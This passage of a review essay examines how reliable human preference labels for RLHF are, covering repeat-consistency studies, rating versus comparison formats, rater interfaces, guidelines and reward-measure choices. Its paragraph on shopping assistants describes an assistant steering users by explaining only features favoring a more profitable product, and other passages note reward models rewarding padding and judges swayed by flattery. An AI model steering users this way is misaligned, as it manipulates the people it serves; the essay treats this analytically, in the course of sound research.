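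Wu argues that silence corrupts the training data whatever its cause, since a platform stores only labels, not private doubts. The 91% figure is evidence that the explanations raters write are unreliable, and that asking raters to confirm a choice would miss many recording errors. It isn't an estimate of how many labels are wrong on ordinary rating platforms, though, because those platforms don't swap raters' choices. Wu would have had to show the same pairs again to find out whether the choices were stable, and leaves this for future work.

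Still, the experiment gives some support to the idea that people construct their preferences. Wu cites a later study in which people who had accepted a swapped face tended to favor that face when they chose again, apparently because believing they had preferred it changed their preference.

### Moral choices over two weeks

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people to make the same choices up to ten times. Participants decided which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney, given eight facts about each, such as the years of life a transplant would add, the number of dependent children and any past violent crimes. Each session contained 60 comparisons. Six of these came up twice in every session, with the facts in a new order each time and the patients randomly placed on the left or right. Of the 1,410 people who took part,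 1,227 passed every attention check, and 404 of those completed at least three sessions within two weeks.

On average, people departed from their own most common answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They were most consistent when seven facts favored one patient and one favored the other. They changed their answers more often when the facts were evenly split, such as four favoring each patient. Someone who guessed every time would depart from their most common answer about 34% to 38% of the time, rather than 50%, because six to ten random answers usually lean one way by chance. So even on the hardest comparisons, most people weren't simply guessing.

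The researchers also fitted a simple model of each person's decisions in each session. Agreement between a person's models fell slightly as the time between sessions grew (correlation −0.12). Gradual changes of mind would produce this pattern, which did not appear in Converse's surveys.

About a third of participants, 147 people, were relatively steady in both their repeated answers and their decision models. Over the sessions, these people tended to rely more on the facts they already considered most important. Keswani and colleagues suggest that they may have been tired and taken a shortcut, or that they may have worked out what mattered to them. An AI system should probably ignore the effects of tiredness and follow a considered view, but researchers can't tell from choices alone which explanation is right. Another 153 people were unsteady on both measures, and models trained on one person's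 choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for this group.

These participants were members of the public making hypothetical medical decisions, not raters comparing chatbot responses. But their comparisons had the same form as those in preference data, and the hard ones resemble cases where a rater's values conflict.

### Evidence that raters are stable

Other studies found that people are fairly consistent when they judge the same AI text twice. In Qiu, Hu and colleagues' (2026) *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, eight people used a five-point scale to rate how similar two responses were overall, in form and in meaning. Each person rated three of the pairs again at least 12 items later, with the responses in the opposite order. Of the 24 repeated ratings of each kind, 16 matched exactly for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning, and none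 differed by more than one point.

The same raters disagreed with one another much more than with themselves. Their agreement with one another on overall similarity was 0.37, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. So two raters who give different labels may each still have a steady view. But the test was small, and all the repeats came within one sitting. Also, judging how alike two texts are leaves less room for competing values than judging which is better.

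When differences in quality are clear, separate raters can agree almost completely. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people scored 300 model responses, and the average correlation between pairs of raters was 0.967. Their scores wouldn't agree so closely if they depended on whatever each person happened to notice. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that ten raters' judgments also stayed fairly consistent when the researchers reworded the instructions, with agreement of 0.80.

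The closest test of actual preferences between AI responses is the small three-day repeat in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. People favored the same response 68% of the time when strong and slight preferences were counted together. Their choices were less consistent than the kidney decisions, even though the researchers had picked pairs that differed substantially.

These results suggest that raters are stable when one response is clearly better and much less stable when the responses are close in quality. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many RLHF tasks plausibly meet the conditions for valid measurement, especially those with clear differences in quality, and they direct their criticism mainly at questions about values.

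### Whether the errors average out

Averaging over many raters cancels individual inconsistencies when they go in both directions, but not when most go the same way. For the app prompts in the PluriHarms pairs, 22% of raters changed their score by more than 30 points, but they moved in both directions, and the two averages differed by only 1.1 points. For the reactor prompts, a similar share changed by that much, but the raters mostly moved the same way, and the averages differed by 14.9 points. More raters there would only have measured the effect of the wording more precisely.

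Even when errors cancel, they make a preference look weaker than it is. Suppose 60% of raters have a view and the other 40% guess. If 80% of those with a view prefer response A, A still wins 68% of the comparisons, but the Bradley-Terry score gap falls from 1.39 to 0.75. If guessing were equally common everywhere, the developer could make up for this by lowering the penalty β. But if raters guess more about political fairness than about formatting, the scores will understate how much they care about fairness relative to formatting.

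Wu measured the effect of random errors by reversing randomly chosen labels in Anthropic's data and training reward models on it. Reversing 20% of labels has the same average effect as having 40% of raters guess. The average score gap between chosen and rejected responses halved when Wu reversed about 16% of the labels for a small model, or 33% for a larger one. The small model's accuracy in predicting the original raters' choices fell much less, by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed and 4.5 points with 30%. Random errors mainly shrank the score gaps and left the order of most responses unchanged, so a developer who checks only accuracy could miss a lot of noise.

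Wu also reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, assuming raters are least certain about these. The small model then disagreed with one trained on uncorrupted labels on 40% of test pairs, almost as many as when Wu reversed half of all labels at random. But undecided raters would get only about half of the close pairs backward, and Wu reversed all of them, so the experiment models a shared bias on close calls better than it models hesitation.

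### Inattention and richer noise models

Another reply is that the raters weren't paying attention. This surely explains some cases, such as the score of 47 for a response that repeated the prompt. It could also explain many of the scores that Ghafouri and colleagues attribute to non-attitudes. They answer that raters who pass attention checks are still inconsistent, and that the inconsistencies vary with wording and content. The kidney study gives stronger evidence, because it excluded everyone who failed a check and still found that people changed their answers more on hard comparisons. People who took longer to decide also tended to be less stable, which is hard to explain by rushing. But the participants who were unsteady on every measure answered faster than those whose decision models stayed the same, so haste probably contributed.

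Statisticians have a more sophisticated reply, which is to model the inconsistency. A reward model could estimate how reliable each rater is, or how hard each pair is to judge. If a rater sees the same pair in different contexts and chooses A 75% of the time, the developer can train on a weak preference for A. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that this is often right for constructed preferences, when the variation comes from weighing legitimate considerations differently. They object that it treats raters who have no preference, or who respond to wording or order, in the same way.

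A model could include separate terms for those cases too, but the data must allow it to estimate them. If every rater sees each prompt once, in one wording, no statistical method can separate the effect of the wording from the raters' view of the content. Similarly, developers cannot learn about religious preferences from replies that are all secular. To fit richer models, developers need to repeat and reword some items.

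### Consistency checks

Ghafouri and colleagues propose four such checks:

- Repeat an item later, to look for non-attitudes.
- Reword an item without changing its meaning, to look for constructed preferences.
- Swap the order of the responses, to find raters who settle for the first acceptable one.
- Compare answers to different items about the same value, to see whether a rater has a coherent position.

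In the simplest version, each rater judges 5% to 8% of their items twice, with at least 20 other items in between. On a job with 10,000 judgments at 50 cents each, repeating 5% adds $250 to a cost of $5,000. The most thorough version repeats 20% to 30% of the items after a week or two and includes interviews with raters, which roughly doubles the cost.

The recommended 15 to 20 repeated pairs per rater are enough to catch people who guess, but not to measure reliability precisely. Suppose a developer keeps only raters who give the same answer on at least 15 of 20 repeated pairs. About 2% of people who guess every time would pass, and about 20% of raters who normally give the same answer four times out of five would fail.

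These checks miss some problems. Two raters can each be consistent even if one takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and the other takes it to mean "comforting". A rater who always picks the longer response can be consistent too. If the same feature of the page influences a rater both times, the two answers will match. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing raters and comparing groups of them to find differences in interpretation.

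Removing inconsistent raters also changes whose judgments remain. In the kidney study, people who took more facts into account were less consistent, so a strict filter would favor people with simple rules. In PluriHarms, it would favor raters who see more harm. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether filtering or weighting raters in this way produces better reward models.

### Assistants that help people form preferences

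If people often form preferences while answering, an assistant could try to help them form them well. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) describes someone who asks for hiking boots but has never heard of lug depth (the depth of the tread), which affects what ground a boot can handle. Asking this person which lug depth they want is useless until the assistant has explained why it matters.

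COPREF, a model of such users, sorts features into three categories borrowed from economics. People already know what they want from some features, such as price, so the assistant only has to ask. They can judge others, such as a style of neckline, only by seeing examples. For the rest, such as the difference between two fabrics, they need an explanation. A simulated user starts out aware of only a few of their preferences and gains others when the assistant asks, shows examples or explains, depending on the kind of feature.

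The team tested the model with 25 people who imagined shopping for a sweater and answered questions about ten features. Every participant asked for examples or an explanation at least once. People stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after an explanation. But the researchers counted any answer that wasn't blank as a preference, so some could be non-attitudes from people who felt they ought to have an opinion by then.

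They then tested five leading language models as shopping assistants for simulated users. Each assistant talked with the user for five turns, then recommended five items, and the user picked one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when it received the user's full preferences at the start, but the user ended up with the right item only 27.6% of the time when the assistant had to draw the preferences out in conversation. No model exceeded 56% in any of the three product categories. The models could search well enough, but they mostly failed to teach users how to recognize the right item or left important features out of their recommendations.

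In this test, each simulated user has a target item from the start, and every preference they form matches it. Real shoppers may have no such target. A shopper might choose the sturdier boot if an assistant explains tread depth, but the lighter one if it explains weight. A company that earns more from one boot could have its assistant explain only the features on which that boot does best, without saying anything false. The test can't detect this kind of steering, because the assistant's explanations can't change which item a simulated user wants.

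A developer could test for steering by having the assistant explain different features first to different shoppers, then checking whether they choose different boots. Customer ratings would be a poor substitute for this test, because shoppers led to the sturdier boot would sincerely prefer it and would probably rate the assistant highly for helping them find it.

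## Rating, ranking and the layout of the task

Developers can influence raters' answers through the design of the rating form, even if the form explains nothing. They decide whether raters see responses one at a time or side by side, and whether raters give a score or make a choice.

### Judging options alone and side by side

Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students how much they would pay for a used music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the larger one, but when each student saw only one, the smaller one got higher offers.

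Hsee's explanation is that some features are hard to judge without a comparison. Few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot, but anyone can tell that a torn cover is a defect. When students see both dictionaries, they learn that one has twice as many entries, so they give the number of entries more weight.

Another experiment tested this by making the hard feature easier to judge. Students priced two CD players, one with clearer sound and one that held more discs. The description gave sound quality as a distortion percentage, which means little to most people, but some students also learned the usual range of distortion among players on the market. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, report the average offers:

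| What students saw | Player with clearer sound | Player with more discs |
|---|---|---|
| Both players | $228 | $204 |
| One player | $212 | $256 |
| Both players and the usual range | $222 | $186 |
| One player and the usual range | $222 | $177 |

Once students knew the range, they favored the clearer player in both layouts.

The layout can also change how much weight people give to fairness. In a 1992 experiment that Hsee and colleagues review, people considered ways to settle a dispute with a neighbor. When the options were shown side by side, 75% found $600 for themselves and $800 for the neighbor more acceptable than $500 each. When people rated the settlements one at a time, 71% rated the equal split higher. People can see that a settlement is unequal without comparing it to another, but they need a comparison to tell whether $600 is a good offer.

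The same thing could happen with AI responses. Suppose someone asks what to check before buying a used car. Response A lists six checks in clean prose, and response B lists the same six and six more, with two spelling mistakes. A rater takes one point off B for the mistakes, whether the responses are shown separately or together. The rater also gives B a quarter of a point for each extra check, but only when the responses are shown together, because otherwise the rater doesn't notice that A lacks those checks. A therefore scores one point higher when the two are rated separately, but B wins by half a point when they are side by side, because its extra checks earn it 1.5 points.

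A reward model fitted to the separate scores would learn only to penalize spelling mistakes, while one fitted to comparisons would also learn to favor longer lists. Favoring longer lists is an improvement if the extra checks are useful, but not if they are padding that looks thorough next to a shorter list. The CD-player result suggests that telling raters how many checks a thorough answer covers would help them notice a short list even when they see it alone.

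Scoring and choosing usually also differ in layout. Raters must see both responses to choose between them, but they can score a response with or without another beside it. In *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026), three people scored each piece of writing separately from 1 to 5, with a second piece on the same screen. The paper calls these ratings "pointwise", although the raters could compare the two pieces as they scored them.

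The type of response and the layout of the task can each affect preferences by themselves. Hsee and colleagues describe a 1997 experiment in which everyone saw the same products together. People who chose one product favored cheaper ones, such as a $139 microwave oven, while people who rated how likely they were to buy each product favored more expensive ones, such as a $179 oven. For gambles, the layout may matter more. Lichtenstein and Slovic's students chose between bets shown side by side but priced them one at a time, so the response and the layout changed together. *How does preference reversal appear and disappear?* tested these changes separately and found that people's preferences depended on whether they saw the gambles together, not on whether they chose or set prices.

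### Scores and rankings of the same responses

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, ran an early test of the two formats on AI text. Thirteen crowdworkers scored single responses from 1 to 7, and thirteen others compared the same responses in pairs and could declare a tie. The team converted the scores into verdicts, so that a 5 beat a 4, and combined three workers' answers in each format. These are the results for 500 pairs:

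| Verdicts from scores and from comparisons | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| The same, including ties in both | 40.6% |
| A tie in one format and a winner in the other | 45.0% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

Bansal and colleagues report that scores and comparisons disagreed in about 60% of cases, but in most of those cases only one format produced a tie. Scores produced more ties than comparisons, 41% against 31%.

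Some of the disagreement also comes from using different people. A fourth worker's comparisons matched the majority of three others 62.7% of the time, with half credit when only one side called a tie. By the same rule, scores and comparisons agree about 63% of the time. Two majorities should match more often than a majority and a single worker, so the format probably has some effect, but a much smaller one than the 60% figure suggests.

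Better evidence comes from what the two formats did to a model. The team had GPT-3.5-Turbo score and compare thousands of responses, and fitted one reward model to its scores and another to its comparisons. A small language model then wrote 64 answers to each new prompt, and each reward model picked the best. People judged the picks against answers from an older OpenAI model. The figures are gains in win rate, in percentage points, over an answer picked at random:

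| Reward model fitted to | Gain when people compared answers | Gain when people scored answers |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 11.2 | 4.3 |
| Scores | 5.3 | 5.0 |

The reward model fitted to comparisons beat the one fitted to scores by almost six points when people compared answers, but had no lead when people scored them. A developer who used comparisons for both training and evaluation would conclude that comparisons make better training data, and might not see that the result depends on the evaluation method. The pattern persisted with GPT-3.5-Turbo as the evaluator when the team converted the scores into pairs so that both reward models trained in the same way.

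It is less clear which qualities raters favored in each format. *Peering Through Preferences* reports in its abstract that people gave denser responses higher scores but preferred more accurate ones in comparisons. An example in the appendix suggests the opposite. Workers judged two attempts to write a fill-in-the-blank question under strict rules, and both broke at least one rule. In the comparison, two of three workers preferred the longer attempt, and one called the shorter one "kind of boring in comparison". Workers who scored the attempts separately gave the longer one a 2 and the shorter one a 4, mostly because of the broken rules. This single example fits Hsee's explanation, since a rater can check one response against a rule but may need a contrast to notice that it is dull. Length had no general effect in the comparisons, where preferred and rejected responses both averaged 49.5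 words.

*Pairwise or Pointwise?* looks for qualities that each format wrongly rewards. Its judges are four open language models from the Llama and Qwen families, so it provides no direct evidence about people. The researchers recorded which of two responses each judge preferred, then rewrote the losing response to make it more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The rewrite reversed the preference about 35% of the time in pairwise comparisons, but only 9% of the time when the judges scored each response separately.

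A judge that gives almost every response the same score would also rarely flip, so a low flip rate doesn't by itself show that separate scoring is better. In another test, the researchers used pairs of responses that followed the formatting instructions equally well, with one response rewritten to add a distracting style. When scoring separately, the judges gave both responses the same score in 85% to 93% of cases, but when comparing them, they called only 2% to 7% ties. The comparison format seems to push these judges to find a difference, and they use style if the responses don't differ in the requested quality.

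### Whether agreement makes a better measure

People may agree more when they compare items than when they score them. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings on five qualities, such as composition and brush technique. Unlike in Bansal's study, the same people used both formats, scoring each painting from 1 to 5 and comparing paintings in pairs. On a scale where 1 means all experts produced the same ranking, agreement was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for scores. Agreement was higher for comparisons in 14 of 15 combinations of quality and type of painting, and the advantage remained when the researchers equalized the number of judgments.

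Zhao and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in how experts use the scale. But this measure compares rankings, so an expert who gives lower scores but otherwise judges the paintings the same way would still agree with the others, apart from ties. The coarse scale probably contributes too, because five scores can't separate 50 paintings.

Higher agreement is useful if it comes from removing such noise, but raters who all favored the longer response would also agree. The painting study also used a standard other than agreement, for which experts discussed the paintings and sorted them into high, medium and low quality. By this standard, rankings from comparisons put 92% of sampled triples in the right order, compared with 86% for scores. That supports comparisons, although the standard was still expert opinion, and trained experts with explicit criteria may be less easily distracted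 than crowdworkers.

The better format also depends on how people will encounter the result. Raters usually compare two responses, but most users see only one. Christopher Hsee and Jiao Zhang argued in *Distinction Bias* (2004) that people who compare options overestimate how much the difference will matter once they have just one. Anvari, Olsen and colleagues repeated two of Hsee and Zhang's experiments in *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*, with mixed results. In the first, people who compared outcomes such as selling 80 or 160 copies of a book overestimated the difference in happiness, but people who compared outcomes that differed in kind did not. By analogy, raters might strongly prefer a response with twelve checks to one with ten, even though users who received either one would be about equally satisfied.

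Seeing one option at a time can also mislead people. Hsee (1998) found that people who saw only a set of 24 intact dishes valued it more than other people valued a set with the same 24, seven more intact dishes and a few broken ones. People who saw both sets recognized that the larger one was worth more, since its owner could throw the broken dishes away. *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better" in Joint Evaluations* (Vonasch, Hung and colleagues, 2023) repeated several of the 1998 experiments. According to *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025), a talk at the psychology conference SIPS, the less-is-better effect appeared in all three experiments, with sizes from 0.32 to 0.99 standard deviations. The evidence that people prefer more when they see both options was weaker.

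A developer could also use both ratings and comparisons. Comparisons give an order but no zero point, so Zhao and colleagues anchored the scale with the paintings whose scores the experts agreed on. Two statistical methods for turning the comparisons into scores then differed by an average of 0.16 points on the five-point scale, compared with 0.28 points without the anchors.

### Position, number of options and reading time

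In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) recorded how 300 people read 1,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data. The text was blurry until the participant moved the mouse over it, so the researchers could estimate which words each person read and for how long. Three people judged each pair, with the two responses in random positions.

They found no bias toward the first or second response (p = 0.593). With almost 3,000 judgments, even a bias of three percentage points would probably have shown up. Some raters could still have favored one position if others favored the opposite one, since their preferences would cancel out in the total. Because the responses were placed at random, any such preference would add noise rather than favor a particular kind of response.

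AI judges can be much more sensitive to order. Bansal and colleagues showed GPT-3.5-Turbo about 42,000 pairs in both orders, and its verdict changed in 47% of them. They recorded those cases as ties. Newer models may do better, and a developer can easily run the same check on any judge.

De Langis and colleagues found that people skipped an average of 22 words in the response they rejected and 16 in the one they chose, mostly near the end. Participants returned to the response they eventually chose in 38% of judgments and to the rejected one in 25%, perhaps to confirm a decision they had already made.

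Skipping text had no visible effect on agreement. Raters who agreed had read 58% of the words, and those who disagreed had read 57%. But raters who all skip the same ending can agree because they missed the same thing. The blurred screen also made reading slower and less natural, so people may skip different amounts on an ordinary page.

Raters who disagreed spent slightly longer on each word than those who agreed (338 milliseconds against 315), probably because some pairs were hard. They were also more likely to go back and forth between the two responses. Slow reading therefore wasn't a sign of reliable answers, and a developer who kept only the slowest judgments might keep more of the difficult pairs rather than more careful work.

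Participants could take as long as they liked, so these figures don't measure the effect of a time limit. The evidence on time limits comes from other tasks. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 study in which people with less time to decide relied more heavily on an AI system's suggestion.

The number of responses on the screen can matter too. In two experiments in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations With Multiple Alternatives* (2017), adding a third option changed the reversals between joint and separate evaluation. Showing only pairs avoids this but takes many more judgments (fifty paintings, for example, make 1,225 pairs). Zhao and colleagues used half the possible pairs, after a test on substitute data suggested this would produce nearly the same ranking as using them all (correlation 0.986).

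### Suggestions from an AI system

Some forms show raters an AI system's answer and ask them to check it. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested such forms with 410 people who labeled the themes in quotes from community conversations, a task that often has several reasonable answers. Some participants saw no suggestions. Others saw either a list of labels from a language model, with or without a note that they came from AI, or a form with the suggested labels already highlighted.

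In the main experiment, people took longer with suggestions, averaging 78 seconds per quote with a list and 66 with highlighted labels, compared with 54 without help. The extra time may have come from a question about how helpful the suggestions were, which only the groups with suggestions had to answer. These groups reported more confidence in their answers, but they failed the comprehension checks about as often as everyone else.

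Annotators also adopted many of the AI system's suggestions, which changed the overall distribution of labels. Testing the system against these labels inflates its score, because the labels have already moved toward its answers. Schroeder and colleagues found that models scored significantly higher when these labels served as the correct answers.

Beck and colleagues studied a task with right answers, asking 2,784 people to check carbon emission figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants accepted more wrong figures when they had to supply the correct figure for every error they flagged. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect. Attitudes toward AI predicted performance better than any demographic characteristic, and people skeptical of AI caught more errors.

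Neither experiment asked people which of two responses they preferred. But a form that preselects the response an AI judge chose gives raters a similar reason to accept it, especially if they have to explain their choice only when they overrule the judge. A developer who wants to know whether the judge's choices match people's can avoid this problem by collecting raters' choices before showing them the judge's.

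### Redesigned interfaces

Comparing two long texts takes a lot of memory and attention. In *DxHF*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) built an interface that uses GPT-4 to break each response into short claims. The interface fades claims that have little to do with the question and draws lines between similar claims in the two responses. Raters can still open the full text.

In a test with 160 people, each participant judged five pairs on an ordinary page and five with DxHF. Accuracy rose from 61.6% to 66.3% with DxHF, and each judgment took 18 seconds longer on average. The gain was 6.4 points among answers that participants were not completely certain about. Some participants found the extra information distracting in simple comparisons.

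"Accuracy" here means agreement with the label in Anthropic's dataset, and according to de Langis and colleagues, only one person labeled each of those pairs. The gain therefore shows that DxHF users more often made the same choice as an earlier rater. They may also have noticed more of what matters, but the test can't confirm that. The test also used only ten pairs, chosen to be similar in length and to need no specialist knowledge.

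DxHF changes which qualities are easy to judge, much as showing two dictionaries together does. A missing fact stands out in a list of claims, but warmth and rhythm are largely lost when software splits the text into single statements. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the design doesn't suit judgments of tone, style or coherence. *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (2026) describes how raters can reorder, select and compare claims, but they still record only which response they prefer, so the extra detail doesn't reach the dataset.

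Shi and colleagues describe Interactive-RLHF, which displays many examples of a system's behavior in a visual overview and lets people compare groups of them instead of pairs, so each answer provides more information. Most tools of this kind are for agents that act in simulated environments. A person can take in many short clips of a robot at a glance, but would have to read through long text responses before comparing groups of them.

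## Instructions, question wording and the purpose raters have in mind

Raters' answers also depend on the question on the form, the guidelines and training they received beforehand, and what they believe their answers are for. In the InstructGPT project, OpenAI told raters to put helpfulness first when they labeled training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. A rater who followed both instructions could have favored a frank answer to a dangerous question in the first phase and rejected it in the second, even though their values had not changed.

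### How much a principle leaves open

Guidelines often focus on a few broad qualities. *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback?* (2024) quotes Askell and colleagues, who wrote in 2021 that they chose "helpful, honest, and harmless" as criteria because the words are "simple and memorable" and seem to cover most of what they want from an AI system. The three words don't settle what to do when the criteria conflict.

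*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who feels tired and has trouble concentrating. One response tells the user to see a doctor at once and mentions depression, diabetes and a brain tumor. Another also recommends a doctor but adds that the doctor will soon make the user feel better. A third promises that the user is healthy and only needs rest. If the guidelines ask for accuracy, referral to experts and less anxiety for the patient but don't rank these principles, raters who accept all three can still pick different responses.

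Buyl and colleagues call this latitude "alignment discretion" and compare it with the discretion of judges. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished rules, which either apply or don't, from principles, which judges must weigh against each other. Judges work within a system of precedent and review, so others can examine and correct how they weigh principles. A rater's click includes no reasons, and a model trained on many clicks can repeat the same weighting in millions of conversations before anyone examines it.

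Buyl and colleagues measured raters' discretion in two safety datasets, Anthropic's comparisons and PKU-SafeRLHF, by checking which response better fits each of a list of principles. They concluded that raters had too much latitude and often used it arbitrarily, choosing against the principles. But Bai and colleagues had let Anthropic's raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, so a choice against a principle on the list wasn't necessarily a failure to follow instructions. Buyl and colleagues also found that reward models can closely reproduce how raters prioritize principles, but language models trained with RLHF may not.

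Replacing raters with an AI judge and a written list of principles doesn't remove the discretion. Buyl and colleagues quote Anthropic's explanation that its method has the model draw one principle from the list each time it compares two responses. No single comparison weighs principles against each other, so their balance depends partly on how often each one comes up. A list with four principles about harm and one about honesty would give harm more influence, even if nobody intended that.

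### Narrowing the question on purpose

A developer can defend detailed instructions by arguing that they are meant to restrict what raters judge. A school is better served by an examiner who marks essays against a rubric than by one who reports which essays they enjoyed. If raters have what Coyne calls the extension role, standing in for the designers, their personal taste is an error that good guidelines reduce.

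The defense works for many tasks. Someone who pays raters to find coding mistakes doesn't need their views on tone. But the instructions change what the labels are evidence of. If raters follow a guideline to prefer responses that take no side on moral controversies, their labels show that they can recognize neutrality, but not that people want neutral models. In PRISM, raters tended to give lower scores to responses in which the model declined to give an opinion.

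Partial compliance makes such labels harder to interpret. Suppose 75% of raters follow the neutrality rule regardless of their own views, and the rest answer by those views. If 40% of people in one country favor neutral responses, those responses win 85% of comparisons (75% plus 40% of the remaining 25%). In a country where 60% favor them, they win 90%. A 20-point difference in opinion becomes a 5-point difference in the labels. A reader who doesn't know about the rule would conclude that both countries overwhelmingly want neutrality.

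Because principles leave so much open, the narrowing is also incomplete. Raters apply the guidelines where these are clear and their own priorities where they aren't, and the dataset doesn't record which they used. A developer could ask raters which principle decided each close case, but the choice-blindness experiment is a reason to be careful with explanations people give after choosing.

### Rater guidelines by the standards of survey research

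In *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) argue that RLHF combines two older practices, survey research and content moderation. Developers collect, filter and add up people's judgments, as survey researchers do, and the result determines what a system may produce, as in content moderation. They examined OpenAI's technical reports, system cards and product documentation since 2017, concentrating on how developers select and instruct raters.

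D'Alonzo and colleagues conclude that current practice falls short of survey standards in construct validity (whether a question measures what the researcher means to measure), in defining the population, and in how developers combine the answers and interpret the result. On the second point, a pollster has to state whom a sample represents before generalizing from it, whereas OpenAI hired InstructGPT's raters partly because they agreed with its researchers.

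Opinion polls and content moderation need opposite kinds of instructions. Telling poll respondents which answers are good would ruin the poll, but moderators need that kind of guidance to make consistent decisions. RLHF raters, like moderators, are typically told what counts as good behavior, yet developers often present the results as if they came from a poll. D'Alonzo and colleagues want developers to disclose enough about these rules for outsiders to see which values they contain, and judge current disclosure insufficient. They don't object to having rules.

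When a project publishes its recruitment rules, readers can consider how those rules might have affected the ratings. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) describes a dataset of judgments about AI-generated images, with raters from the online platform Prolific sampled by gender, ethnicity and age. Raters had to live in the United States or the United Kingdom, speak fluent English, have at least a technical or community college education, hold an approval rating of 95 or above, and have opted in to studies with harmful content. The last rule protects people who don't want to see disturbing images, but it also excludes their judgments, and they might well have rated more of the images harmful.

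### Three ways to judge an unfinished path

Instructions can also determine how raters turn what they care about into a choice. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, studied this with a driving game. A vehicle moves around a grid. It loses a point for each move, gains a point for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its goal. People compare pairs of short stretches of driving, most of which stop before the goal.

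Suppose the vehicle starts five moves from the goal. On path A it drives three squares in the wrong direction and picks up a coin. On path B it drives three squares toward the goal and finds no coins. Path A has earned more so far, but the driver on path B has made better decisions. There are three ways to score them:

- **Partial return** is the sum of the rewards along the path.
- **Regret** is the amount lost through poor decisions. For each move, it takes the total that a perfect driver could expect before the move, subtracts the total a perfect driver could expect after choosing that move, and adds up the differences.
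- **Change in expected return** is the partial return plus the value of the final position, minus the value of the starting position. The value of a position is what a perfect driver could expect to earn from there.

From the start, a perfect driver would earn 50 − 5 = 45 points. Path A ends eight moves from the goal, with 42 points still to earn, and path B ends two moves away, with 48.

| | Path A (coin) | Path B (toward the goal) |
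|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −2 | −3 |
| Best possible final total | 40 | 45 |
| Regret | 5 | 0 |
| Change in expected return | −5 | 0 |

Someone who goes by partial return picks A, but going by regret or the change in expected return leads to B. These last two measures never disagree when every move has a certain outcome, because the change in expected return is then the negative of the regret.

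Change in expected return and regret can disagree when luck matters. In another version of the game, a vehicle that enters a tunnel comes out of a different tunnel at random, and one exit has a sheep on it, which costs 50 points and ends the game. Suppose the vehicle is again five moves from the goal, and a tunnel offers an even chance of coming out one move from the goal or hitting the sheep. Entering costs a point, so the gamble is worth −1 + (49 − 50)/2 = −1.5, compared with 45 for driving on. If the vehicle enters and is lucky, its change in expected return is −1 + 49 − 45 = +3, but its regret is 45 − (−1.5) = 46.5. The driver ended up better off than one who drove on, despite making a far worse decision. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give the example of a lottery, where partial return reflects that winning is better than losing, while regret reflects that buying the ticket was a mistake.

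An RLHF algorithm has to assume one of these measures. It puts the difference between two paths' scores into the Bradley-Terry formula, then searches for the rewards that best explain people's choices. Most methods, including that of Christiano and colleagues, assume partial return. If raters who picked path B were judging by regret, an algorithm that assumes partial return will infer the wrong rewards for coins and moves.

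The distinction disappears in most chatbot training because raters judge a complete response rather than part of a sequence. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect it to matter more as developers train language models on longer tasks. For example, a rater who sees the first hour of two coding agents' work might compare how many tests pass so far or consider which agent is on course to finish.

### Showing, training and rewording

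Researchers usually respond to such a mismatch by looking for a formula that describes people better. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead tried to change how people answer. They taught every participant the point values, so the true rewards were known, and then tested three interventions. Each intervention had a control group and separate groups steered toward different measures.

In the first experiment, the page displayed each path's partial return or regret, but the researchers didn't tell participants to use these numbers. This experiment was a proof of concept, since a developer who already knew the rewards wouldn't need raters. In the second, participants learned to calculate one of the measures and practiced with feedback. The researchers then asked them about that measure directly, for example which path had the highest "score so far". In the third, only the question changed. The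 control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", and the others saw either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" (for partial return) or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" (for regret).

The researchers also ran two follow-ups. In one, people trained on the driving game then judged a space game with different rewards. The other tested reworded questions in the game with tunnels. The table gives the share of choices that matched the measure each group was steered toward:

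| Intervention | Target measure | Control group | Steered group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the numbers | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Showing the numbers | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| New question | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
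| New question | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |
| New question, game with tunnels | Change in expected return | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| New question, game with tunnels | Regret | 65.9% | 61.2% |

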